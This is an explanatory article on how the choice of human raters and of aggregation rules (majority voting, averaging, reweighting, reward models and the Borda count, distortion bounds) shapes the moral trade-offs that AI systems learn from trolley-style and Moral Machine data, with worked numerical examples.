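# How the choice of human raters shapes the moral trade-offs that AI systems learn

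## Moral-judgment data and the people who provide it

Developers can train AI systems on people's moral judgments. They show people cases (a road accident, a story about a broken promise, two answers from a chatbot) and ask for a verdict on each. They then train a model until its outputs match the verdicts, and the model answers cases that nobody judged. A *rater* is a person whose judgments are included in a dataset used to train or test such a system, and a *rater pool* is all the raters behind one dataset. People disagree about moral questions, so the model's answers may depend on whom the developers asked.

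Psychologists call a case in which harming one person would save several others a *sacrificial dilemma*. Hao, Liu and Li (2015), in *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, gave one to 65 college students. A big ball is rolling towards five strangers, who do not see it and will be badly hurt unless you pull a string. Pulling it sends the ball down another track, where it will badly hurt one person instead. When that person was also a stranger, the students split about evenly on whether to pull the string. When it was a relative or a best friend, most refused. Twenty-seven students would harm the lone stranger but not the relative, and only one would do the reverse.

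All 65 students correctly answered control questions about the scene, such as whether the five people could see the ball, so they did not differ over the facts. Ordinary moral disputes often involve factual disagreement too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that people disagree about the death penalty partly because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Better evidence could in principle settle that part of the dispute, but it could do little to resolve a disagreement between two students who both know that either one relative or five strangers will get hurt. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, the philosopher Charles Stevenson held that people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about ethics. Philosophers have not settled whether such disputes would survive long reflection and the removal of every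 bias. Training can proceed without an answer, because the procedure fits the model to the choices people made, whatever explains them.

The students' judgments depended on *social distance*, which is how weakly a rater or agent is tied to a person. A sister is close, a fellow club member is more distant, and a stranger is more distant still. *Partiality* is giving more weight to the interests of people one is close to, as when a student lets five strangers get hurt to spare a cousin.

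Hao and colleagues also used a second version, in which the only way to stop the ball is to push a big person off a footbridge. In this version, fewer than half of the students would harm even a stranger. The footbridge changes two things. One is *physical distance*, how far away in space the person harmed or in need is. A child drowning at your feet is near and a child starving on another continent is far, though both may be strangers to you. The other is *personal force*, harm done by the agent's own muscles. Shoving a man off a bridge involves personal force, but opening a trapdoor under him with a switch does not, even if you stand beside him. Hao and colleagues suggest that nearness may draw attention to the victim's welfare, but the footbridge result alone cannot show whether the nearness or the push explains the students' reluctance.

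### The forms the data take

A dataset of moral judgments consists of scenarios, which describe situations, and labels, which record people's judgments of them. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in its survey of 45 such datasets. The raters, who supply the labels, are often not the people who supply the scenarios. For instance, the Scruples dataset takes its scenarios from a Reddit forum where users describe personal conflicts, and some of its labels from other users' verdicts on who was in the wrong.

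The simplest label is a forced choice between two outcomes. From many such choices, a model can learn which outcomes people tend to favor and, if the cases vary the number and kind of victims, roughly how much of one thing people would give up for another. A single choice doesn't show how torn the rater was, but response times can provide some of that information. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 22,451 choices by American visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that poses dilemmas about self-driving cars. It found that people answered more slowly when the fitted model gave the two options nearly equal odds. Most datasets record the choice but not how long it took. Another way to capture uncertainty is to let raters decline to choose. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gave its raters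 a neutral option and counted each neutral answer as half a vote for each action.

Raters can use a scale to judge how wrong or how acceptable an act is. The scale records the strength of the judgment and, unlike a forced choice, lets a rater condemn both options or permit both. But the rating may not show what the rater would do. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* describes an experiment in which 240 participants evaluated 24 dilemmas, answering either "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…". Closeness to the potential victim influenced what people said they would do more than what they called acceptable. The wording of the question therefore matters as well as the choice of raters. The same people are likely to introduce more partiality into a dataset if developers ask what they would do rather than what is acceptable.

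The third form of data came in with chatbots. A rater sees two answers from an AI system and records which is better. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the raters as usually paid crowdworkers or contractors. Suppose a user asks whether it would be wrong to let the ball hit five strangers because the person on the other track is his brother. One answer says that five people matter more than one, and the other says that nobody could blame him. A rater who prefers the gentler answer may believe that brothers come first, or may just like the tone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bias towards longer answers among the common errors in such data, and adds that some tasks may have no single correct preference. A model can learn from these comparisons what sort of answer people favour, but the comparisons don't separate raters' moral views from everything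 else that makes an answer pleasant to read.

### Two routes from data to machine

One approach is to build a model only for dilemmas. Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by features such as how many of the people are old, are doctors, or are crossing on a red light. The model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights for each outcome, and predicts that a rater is more likely to choose the outcome with the higher total. If a rater saves a female doctor rather than a man, the weight for "doctor" or the weight for "female" may explain the choice, and only more cases can show which. A visitor to the website normally judges just 13 cases, too few to estimate all of their weights, so Kim and colleagues assume that each person's weights vary around those of a group, such as a country, and use the group's answers to help estimate each individual's weights.

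Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that decides moral dilemmas using about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the same website. It learns a model of each voter, merges these models into one summary, and applies a voting rule to the summary for each new dilemma. The system picks the option that society regards as least bad, and they state that "society" here means the voters who supplied the comparisons. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) instead fits 24 weights to each country's answers and treats each of 137 countries as one voter, so a country gains no extra votes from having more visitors to the site.

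Weights of this kind can be mistaken for exchange rates. An *exchange rate* is the number of people of one kind whose rescue counts as just as good as the rescue of one person of another kind. For example, a rater who is indifferent between saving one child and saving two adults has an exchange rate of two adults to one child. How often people choose the child does not give this number. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that if people prefer a young patient to an old one nine times in ten, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. Nearly everyone might prefer the young patient only slightly. The warning was about a system for matching kidney donors with patients, which used weights based on choice frequencies to break ties.

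The other route starts from a language model that has already learned from a great deal of moral talk in its training text. Developers then tune it on human feedback. In the most familiar version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a *reward model* to predict which of two outputs raters prefer. Human labour is scarce and slow, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the reward model scores further answers in the raters' place, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Developers can also skip the reward model and tune a language model directly on verdicts about everyday acts, as they did for Delphi, an early system for answering moral questions.

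A language model tuned in either way has no readable list of weights, so researchers have to infer its trade-offs from its answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks a model to compare different quantities of different goods, including human lives. It then fits a curve to the value of each good and computes how many units of one are worth a given amount of another.

On both routes, somebody has to decide what to do when raters disagree. *Aggregation* is the rule that combines many raters' judgments into one label, score or policy. If six raters in ten would pull the string, a majority vote labels the case "pull", and the label does not record that four disagreed. Majority voting and averaging are the usual rules for classifiers that need a single label per case, according to *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022).

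The result of aggregation depends on the pool's *composition*, meaning the shares of the pool that belong to each country, age group, sex, religion or other group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool is four-fifths city dwellers and one-fifth villagers, and that 60% of the city dwellers and 30% of the villagers would pull the string. Overall, 54% would pull it, so the majority label is "pull". If the pool had equal numbers of each group and their opinions stayed the same, only 45% would pull it, and the majority label would be "don't pull".

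### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims need separate support: that groups of people judge a case differently, that the difference passes into a trained model, and that the model ought to reflect it. Each could be true while the next is false, so a difference in judgments between places does not by itself show that a model trained on one place's judgments has the wrong values for another.

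Experiments that do not involve AI can test whether groups of people make different moral judgments. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, set up a sacrificial choice with real consequences in the laboratory and found Chinese participants less willing than British ones to sacrifice one person for five. But groups do not always differ. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 550 raters chose between actions that express psychological traits, and their choices were similar across all recorded demographic groups. The field has also paid little attention to the question. Hester and Gray, in *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers*, reviewed 48 articles from a meta-analysis on moral judgment and found that only six acknowledged that the identity of the person judging might change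 the result.

A real difference between groups can still fail to reach the model. A majority vote may erase it, or patterns learned from the language model's training text may outweigh it. A model can also learn something as a moral view that never was one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters sometimes have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So a gap between two groups' labels might reflect different values or different amounts of guessing. The direct test is to train models on different groups' judgments and compare them, as *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) did with American and German raters.

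The claim that a model *ought* to reflect its raters is a moral one, and no number of labels can establish it. The case for it starts from the lack of an agreed list of ethical principles to program in. Noothigattu and colleagues propose aggregating people's opinions instead, and they cite an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that the aggregate may be morally better than any individual, because one person's idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out. This seems right for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging will not remove a prejudice that most of the raters share.

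Clausen and colleagues object that researchers often report a model's "accuracy" against human labels, as though the majority were correct by definition, when "agreement" would describe what they measured. Partiality illustrates the difference. Philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) calls partialists hold that some favouring of family and friends is admirable in its own right, while impartialists either deny this or try to derive it from a deeper equal concern for everyone. A dataset can show how many raters favour their relatives, but both camps could accept the figure without changing their views. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), a study of how language models respond to such cases, warns against pushing models towards one normative answer because this may suppress trade-offs that depend on relationships and culture. That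 warning is itself a moral position, and an impartialist might well reject it.

### Why the usual rater pool is a common worry

Developers mostly recruit raters through crowdwork platforms and social media, where finding them is cheap. Survey organisations often try to draw a random sample when they want to describe a country's opinions, but crowdsourcing for AI datasets generally involves no such sampling plan. Clausen and colleagues describe crowdworkers as often younger, liberal and North American. People without an internet connection or English have little chance of becoming raters. Psychology has a similar problem with samples that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). Gold and colleagues note that most research on trolley problems used Western participants and assumed that the results would hold for everyone else.

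Reusing data between datasets makes this problem worse. Clausen and colleagues trace most of the datasets in their survey back to three, all built largely from Reddit and crowdwork. A researcher who tests a model on several of the surveyed datasets may think that several independent groups of people have confirmed the result, when much of the evidence comes from the same narrow sources.

Aggregating raters' judgments can remove what variety the pool had. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a critical study of Delphi, argues that the final model does not reflect the diverse judgments its makers set out to collect, and that the missing minority views may belong disproportionately to historically marginalised groups. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi's raters as mostly educated crowdworkers based in the United States.

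All this gives reason to suspect that a given model has inherited a Western outlook, but it doesn't prove it. A more varied pool of raters would not guarantee more varied moral views, either. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), another critique of Delphi, calls demographic attributes "at best, an imperfect proxy for diversity of moral views". Young graduates from twenty countries could hold much the same opinions, while a single American town may contain both people who would pull the string on their own brother and people who would never pull it on anyone.

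## How training combines many raters into one set of trade-offs

A model fitted to many people's choices has to give one answer where those people gave several. Most fitting procedures treat the disagreement as noise or average it away, so the resulting exchange rate may match no individual rater's. The rate also changes with the mix of raters. How much it changes depends on the aggregation rule, and an invented example with two groups of raters shows why.

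### Weights, utilities and choices

Researchers who model moral choices usually give each rater a set of weights for features such as the number of strangers or relatives who survive. The weighted total for an outcome is its *utility*. A rater chooses the outcome with the higher utility more reliably when the gap is large, and the *logistic rule* makes this exact. If U₁ and U₂ are the utilities of two outcomes, the probability of choosing outcome 1 is

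P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U₁ − U₂)))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model when it describes comparisons between pairs. Reward models for chatbots also use it, but they compute each answer's utility with a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

An exchange rate is a ratio of two weights. If saving a stranger has a weight of 1 and saving a close person has a weight of 2, the rater is indifferent between saving one close person and saving two strangers. Doubling both weights leaves the ratio at 2 but makes the rater more consistent. Given a choice between four strangers and one close person, they now choose the strangers 98% of the time instead of 88%.

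Reading off a rate this way rests on several assumptions. Adding up weights assumes that the fifth stranger counts for as much as the first. Some people would let any number of strangers die before harming their own child, and no finite ratio describes them. The ratio can also include the effects of motives that the model has no feature for. Suppose that saving the strangers always means pulling a string, as it did in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. If a rater values a close person at two strangers, and their reluctance to act weighs as much as one more, they will be undecided when three strangers could be saved. A model with no feature for acting would give an exchange rate of 3, which wrongly counts the reluctance to act as partiality.

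### Two groups in one pool

Suppose raters choose between saving one close person and saving n strangers. Raters in group A value one close person as much as 2 strangers, and those in group B as much as 6. Everyone gives each stranger a weight of 1, so the chance of choosing the strangers is the logistic function of n − 2 in group A and n − 6 in group B. With four strangers at stake, raters in group A choose the strangers 88% of the time and those in group B 12% of the time.

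If 80% of the pool belongs to group A, raters choose to save the strangers in 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12% = 73% of cases. If only 20% belongs to group A, they do so in 27%. A trained system can widen this gap. If it always takes the option that its model scores higher, it will always save the strangers after training on the first pool and always save the close person after training on the second, even though 27% of the choices in each pool went the other way.

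The exchange rate of the 80:20 pool depends on how it is calculated. The pool's choices split evenly at about 2.5 strangers, while the average of the raters' own rates is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8. A majority vote among raters who never made a slip would give 2, because group A would win every vote and group B's views would have no effect.

Developers who fit one set of weights to everybody's choices get yet another figure. They look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, assuming that all raters share the same weights and differ only by chance. If the questions cover every number of strangers from one to eight equally often, the best fit to a large 80:20 pool gives a stranger a weight of about 0.66 and the close person about 1.75. The exchange rate is then about 2.65, though a different range of questions would shift it somewhat. Every rater in the pool gives a stranger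 a weight of 1, but the fitted weight is lower because this method treats disagreement between the two groups as indecision within each rater.

The rules also react differently to a change in composition:

| Share of A : B in the pool | Majority vote without noise | Point where choices split evenly | Mean of the raters' rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 : 20 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 60 : 40 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
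| 50 : 50 | tied from 2 to 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 : 80 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The mean rises steadily as group B grows. The noiseless majority stays at 2 until the groups are equal and then jumps to 6, so a small change in recruitment could move it from 2 to 6 or have no effect. In the 80:20 pool, the choice of rule makes little practical difference, because strangers come in whole numbers and all three rules favor saving three strangers over the close person. In the 60:40 pool, the noiseless majority still favors saving three strangers, but the other two rules favor saving the close person.

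### Reweighting the pool

Suppose the developers have the 80:20 pool but want their model to fit a population that is half A and half B. They can weight each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. A member of group A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and a member of group B gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. (These weights apply to raters, unlike the weights that a rater gives to features.) Each group then has half of the total weight, and the even split moves from 2.5 strangers to 4.

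Reweighting makes the result less precise, because 200 of the 1,000 raters now determine half of it. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For this pool it is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640. The reweighted pool carries about as much information as 640 raters with equal weights, and its margin of error is a quarter wider. The loss is modest here but grows quickly as a group gets scarcer. If only 20 of the 1,000 raters belonged to group B, each would count 25 times, the effective sample size would fall to about 78, and one careless rater in group B would do as much damage as about 49 in group A.

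Reweighting cannot correct every fault in a pool of raters. If a group has no members in the pool, there are no answers to weight. Reweighting also doesn't help if the members who took part are untypical of their group. Suppose the members of group B who answer online surveys value a close person at 3 strangers, while the rest of their group says 6. Reweighting them to half of the total puts the even split at 2.5, when the true figure for the population is 4, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Developers also need to have recorded the characteristic that divides the raters. They may know each rater's country, for example, when the raters differ by whether they grew up in a large family. Developers must also decide for themselves which population to match.

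### Three ways of fitting the Moral Machine data

Researchers have turned the choices of the Moral Machine's visitors into models in quite different ways.

Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome by 23 features, most of them counts of characters such as girls, doctors and dogs. For each voter, they estimate the weights that make that voter's choices most probable. They assume the noise in those choices follows a normal distribution, which gives a curve very similar to the logistic rule's. They then average the 1.3 million sets of weights. In a new dilemma, the system adds up the averaged weights for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

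In the 80:20 pool, this procedure would give a stranger an average weight of 1 and a close person 2.8, so the exchange rate would be 2.8. But the result also depends on how consistently each group answers. If B's members answered less consistently, with weights of 0.5 for a stranger and 3 for a close person, each of them would still have an exchange rate of 6. The averages would become 0.9 and 2.2, and the pooled rate would fall to about 2.4 because group B would have less influence on it.

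Noothigattu and colleagues treat the last step as an election and prove that the result is the same under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it gained support. Every such rule selects the option with the highest total. This is because, under the averaged model, a ranking that puts the better option above the worse one is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped, so no such rule can choose the worse option and reject the better one. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method to other definitions of when one option dominates another, including one based on majority preference, and finds that many well-known rules still select the dominating option.

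The theorem applies only to the votes implied by the averaged model, after averaging has already settled the disagreement between voters. Real voters could still divide in ways that make the rules produce different winners, as groups A and B do. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore checked the averaged model against an election among individual voter models sampled from the full set. The two picked the same winner in 98.2% of test cases with two options and in 95.1% with ten.

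So averaging lost little compared with the individual models. It is less clear whether those models describe the voters accurately, since each was learned from only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with only ten features, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models learned from 100 did so 92.4% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have too little data for accurate voter models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average.

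Kim and colleagues deal with limited data by using a *hierarchical Bayesian* model, in which a group's answers inform the estimate for each member. The model estimates each member's weights at the same time as the group's norm (its average weights) and the bell-shaped spread of members around that norm.

A simplified version with one number per person shows the effect. Suppose the norm in group B is 6 strangers per close person, with a variance of 1 between members, and one member's few answers suggest a value of 3, with an error variance of 3. The best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, which gives (6/1 + 3/3) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 5.25. If the same person answered many more questions and the error variance fell to 1/3, the estimate would drop to 3.75. The estimate for someone who answers few questions therefore stays close to the group norm, and it moves toward the person's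 own answers as they answer more.

The model also learns which weights are correlated. Kim and colleagues suggest that a culture that values infants highly will probably also value pregnancy highly, so evidence about one can improve the estimate of the other. To test the model, they used eight of each respondent's answers to predict the other five. The hierarchical model's predictions improved as the sample grew, while those of a version that treated respondents as unrelated did not.

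This method has a clear advantage for a mixed pool because it keeps groups separate. It does not specify how to merge them, which Kim and colleagues leave to methods such as Noothigattu's. It also carries over any error in the norm. If the members of group B who took part are atypical, the model's estimate of a typical member will be skewed towards them.

The third approach ignores who the raters are. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, pooled 15.2 million choices between two sets of pedestrians and trained a neural network to predict them. The network received 42 numbers describing the dilemma and none describing the person who answered. The researchers also fitted simpler models to the same choices, including one with a single weight for each type of character plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. That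 model predicted 75.6% of choices correctly, compared with 76.8% for the network.

No model could have done much better without information about the raters. Always predicting the majority's choice for each dilemma in the data would match only 80.4% of individual choices, so about a fifth of the answers went against the majority. Some of these were surely mistakes and others real disagreement, but a network can't distinguish the two without information about who gave each answer.

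Agrawal and colleagues used the network mainly to find out what the simple model had missed. They compared the simple model's predictions with the network's rather than with the raw data, because results from a single dilemma can mislead. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants let four people die to save a dog and three cats. Only 11% to 26% made a similar choice in 44 similar dilemmas, and the network predicted 17% for the first.

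The comparison showed that people save humans over animals more consistently than the characters' separate weights would predict, so Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans. The model then predicted choices poorly whenever the human was a criminal, so they excluded criminals from the rule. A new experiment confirmed the pattern: paid online participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult man.

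The network learned from the raters' pooled choices to give criminals less protection, as it would learn any other attitude common among the raters. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the result as dehumanisation, because they argue that a wish to punish criminals or prevent future harm would already show in the low weight the model gives them. Whichever explanation is right, a car that followed the network's predictions would give criminals less protection.

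### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that under Noothigattu's averaging, a group that makes up a fifth of the voters wins less than a fifth of its disputes with the majority, even though the average gives every voter the same say. They consider a majority and a minority, each with one set of weights shared by all its members. They represent each set as an arrow of length one, draw dilemmas from a distribution that favours no direction, and look only at those where the two groups would choose differently.

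The averaged arrow points closer to the majority's than the group sizes would suggest, so the minority has less influence than its size implies, and this shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. In this set-up, a 20% minority gets its way in about 18% of disputed cases when its arrow is 60 degrees from the majority's, about 16% at 90 degrees, and only 6% at 150 degrees. Arrows that point in nearly opposite directions mostly cancel out, and what remains lies along the longer one. The shortfall would be negligible for Groups A and B, which are only about 17 degrees apart. It matters for groups with sharply opposed values, who presumably have the most reason to care about it.

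Raters could also lie. If the members of group A knew that the system would average everyone's exchange rate, they could claim a rate of 1 instead of 2. The mean of the 80:20 pool would then fall from 2.8 to exactly 2, their true rate. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always find a false report with this effect, whatever the minority reports. When the groups are nearly opposed and nearly equal in size, no pair of reports is stable, since one side can always gain by changing its report. Otherwise, a stable pair exists, and under it the majority wins every disputed case.

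The proof requires the members of a group to know the sizes of the groups and roughly where the average lies, but it does not require them to conspire. That knowledge seems realistic for a charity whose staff and donors vote on where food goes, but less so for anonymous visitors to a website, who have little idea who else is voting. The proof also assumes two uniform groups, which is a strong simplification, though Feffer and colleagues say that the problems would not disappear if members of the same group differed.

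Other rules also have faults. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this set-up, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one rater at random and using that person's weights gives each group a chance of winning equal to its share of the pool, and nobody has a reason to lie. In the 80:20 pool, the system would have an 80% chance of using an exchange rate of 2 and a 20% chance of using a rate of 6. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have found this unattractive because it leaves too much to chance, and few people would want a randomly chosen stranger to set the rules for every car. None of these proofs addresses the moral question of whether the majority should prevail.

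### Reward models and the Borda count

A reward model for a chatbot gives each answer one score and adjusts the scores until they fit the comparisons, without ever explicitly averaging weights. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which aggregation rule this amounts to. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the model does not receive as input. The rater's identity is the obvious example, because developers usually combine the data anonymously.

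Their main theorem is that the fitted scores rank the options in the same order as the *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option in a comparison. The Borda count is also an old voting rule, in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns points for every rival ranked below them. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a model that can give any option any score.

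For example, suppose a boat can save one person close to the rater, five strangers, or three strangers. Group B makes up 60% of the raters and group A the other 40%, and no rater makes a mistake. Members of B rank the close person first, then the five strangers, then the three. Members of A rank the five strangers first, then the three, then the close person.

The close person wins 60% of comparisons with either group of strangers, so their average is 60%. The five strangers win only 40% of comparisons with the close person, but everybody prefers saving five strangers to saving three, so the five average 70%. The three strangers average 20%. The reward model therefore scores the five strangers highest, and a chatbot trained on it will recommend saving them, although 60% of the raters would save the close person. If the developers had never asked the same raters about the three strangers,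 the close person would have scored highest.

Measured in strangers, the average value of the close person is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4, which is less than 5, so the Borda count agrees with the average utility here and the majority does not. But it agrees only by luck. If B's members valued a close person at 60 strangers instead of 6, the average would rise to 36.8, but their answers to these questions would not change, and neither would the scores.

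Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that deterministically turns such comparisons into scores can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data. They also show that ordinary preference learning does recover it when the raters' departures from the average are independent from one option to another and follow the same distribution. Random lapses of attention might meet this condition, but partiality does not, because it pushes group B towards the same option every time.

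Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Grants matter a great deal to the minority who need them and only slightly bother everyone else, so mentioning them would raise average utility. The reward model learns to leave them out because each comparison counts once, however much is at stake for the person answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that strong preferences should always count for more, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

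They propose that a reward model should learn a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Developers could tell from a wide spread that some hidden difference between raters, or between the instructions they followed, was affecting the verdicts, but they would still have to decide which side to take.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the result can get. They define *distortion* as the best average utility that any permitted model could give its users, divided by the average utility the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users get half the average utility that was possible. Distortion describes the worst case over all possible populations, so a typical population may fare much better.

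In their model, each user gives every option a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses by the logistic rule, after multiplying the gap in utility by a number β. A large β means that users nearly always pick the option they prefer. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.3 when β is 2, about 2.1 when β is 4, and about 5 when β is 10. More data from new users does not help, because the comparisons do not contain the missing information.

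The proof uses a small minority with strong feelings. Let β be 4, and suppose about 9.4% of users value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The remaining 90.6% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.05. When the special option is compared with another, minority members pick it 98% of the time and majority members pick it 45% of the time. Across all users, every comparison splits 50:50, so the data don't show which option is special, even though its average utility is 0.094 and the others' is 0.045. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out for large gaps, so a preference twenty times as strong moves the probability of a choice only about ten times as far from 50%.

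Standard RLHF does worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that if there is no limit on how far training can change the model, RLHF's guaranteed distortion is at least about β, or twice the minimum, when β is large. In practice, developers limit the change to keep the tuned model close to the original language model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

Their example has three options. Most raters love option C, care little for A and slightly less for B, while a tiny minority loves B alone. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, so the reward model ranks A and B by how often each beats C. The minority's votes for B over C are enough to rank B above A, though most raters prefer A to B. This ranking would do no harm if the chatbot could give C. But if the original language model almost never produces C, and training is not allowed to move the chatbot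 far from that model, the chatbot ends up giving B. The example depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be without that mismatch.

They find that a different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the unavoidable minimum exactly. It compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them, and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average. This protects average utility across the population, but a small group could still do badly.

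*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses that weakness by letting the chatbot give different answers to different users. The method needs to know which of several listed groups each user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. With enough data, it achieves the same bound as Nash learning for every listed group at once. The data required grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share, so rare groups require a lot of data, as they do in reweighting.

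If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the chatbot is free to give it, the loss for that group nearly disappears. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. Under their method, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

A chatbot could use such a method to tell a member of group A that three strangers outweigh a friend and a member of group B that they do not. People asking for advice can each get a different answer, but a self-driving car whose brakes have failed can take only one action, which affects everyone in the road. Its developers would still have to settle on a single set of trade-offs.

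## How acceptable sacrifice varies between countries

The more moral judgments vary between countries, the worse a single set of trade-offs would fit people around the world. The largest comparison of countries comes from the Moral Machine website, whose data Noothigattu, Kim, Agrawal and their colleagues all modelled. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. A separate part of the site later collected answers to traditional trolley problems. Anyone with an internet connection could take part in either, so neither dataset is a random sample of a country's people.

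### The task and the nine attributes

Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a pushchair, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

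A session consists of 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 test six attributes, with two dilemmas each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against large, and high social status against low. Every dilemma also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the group are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice.

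Because the dilemmas combined attributes at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one by subtraction. They took the probability that visitors spared characters with an attribute and subtracted the probability that they spared characters with the opposite one, averaging over everything else in the dilemma. For age, the difference was 0.49. These dilemmas always pitted a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The preference for letting the car stay on course was only 0.06, or a split of about 53 to 47.

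Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a lone cat than a lone adult. Criminals ranked between dogs and cats, and Agrawal and colleagues later found that their network also gave criminals little protection.

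These effects depend on which groups the site sets against each other, so they don't show how many people in one group respondents would sacrifice to save one person in another. Awad and colleagues expect that some effects, including that of age, would halve if half the dilemmas had similar characters on both sides.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They rescaled each effect to show how far a country lay above or below the international average. They then grouped the countries with a clustering algorithm, which started with each country on its own and repeatedly merged the most similar groups.

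The countries fell into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French links. Leaving out everyone who had opened the written descriptions barely changed the clusters, so translation alone probably does not explain them.

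The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in Southern countries favoured women and fit people especially strongly, and gave humans less priority over pets. In all three clusters, people had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for sparing people crossing legally.

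Rescaling can make small differences between countries look large, and the unscaled differences are more modest. In the plots in Awad and colleagues' supplement, the national effects for saving more lives run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so visitors saved the larger group about 70% of the time in some countries and 80% in others. For saving humans over pets, the range is roughly 0.3 to 0.7, or 65% to 85%. A model that only had to choose between five people and one would therefore learn much the same answer from any country's majority. Models trained on different countries' answers are more likely to disagree when two preferences conflict, such as when a car can save either two children or three pensioners.

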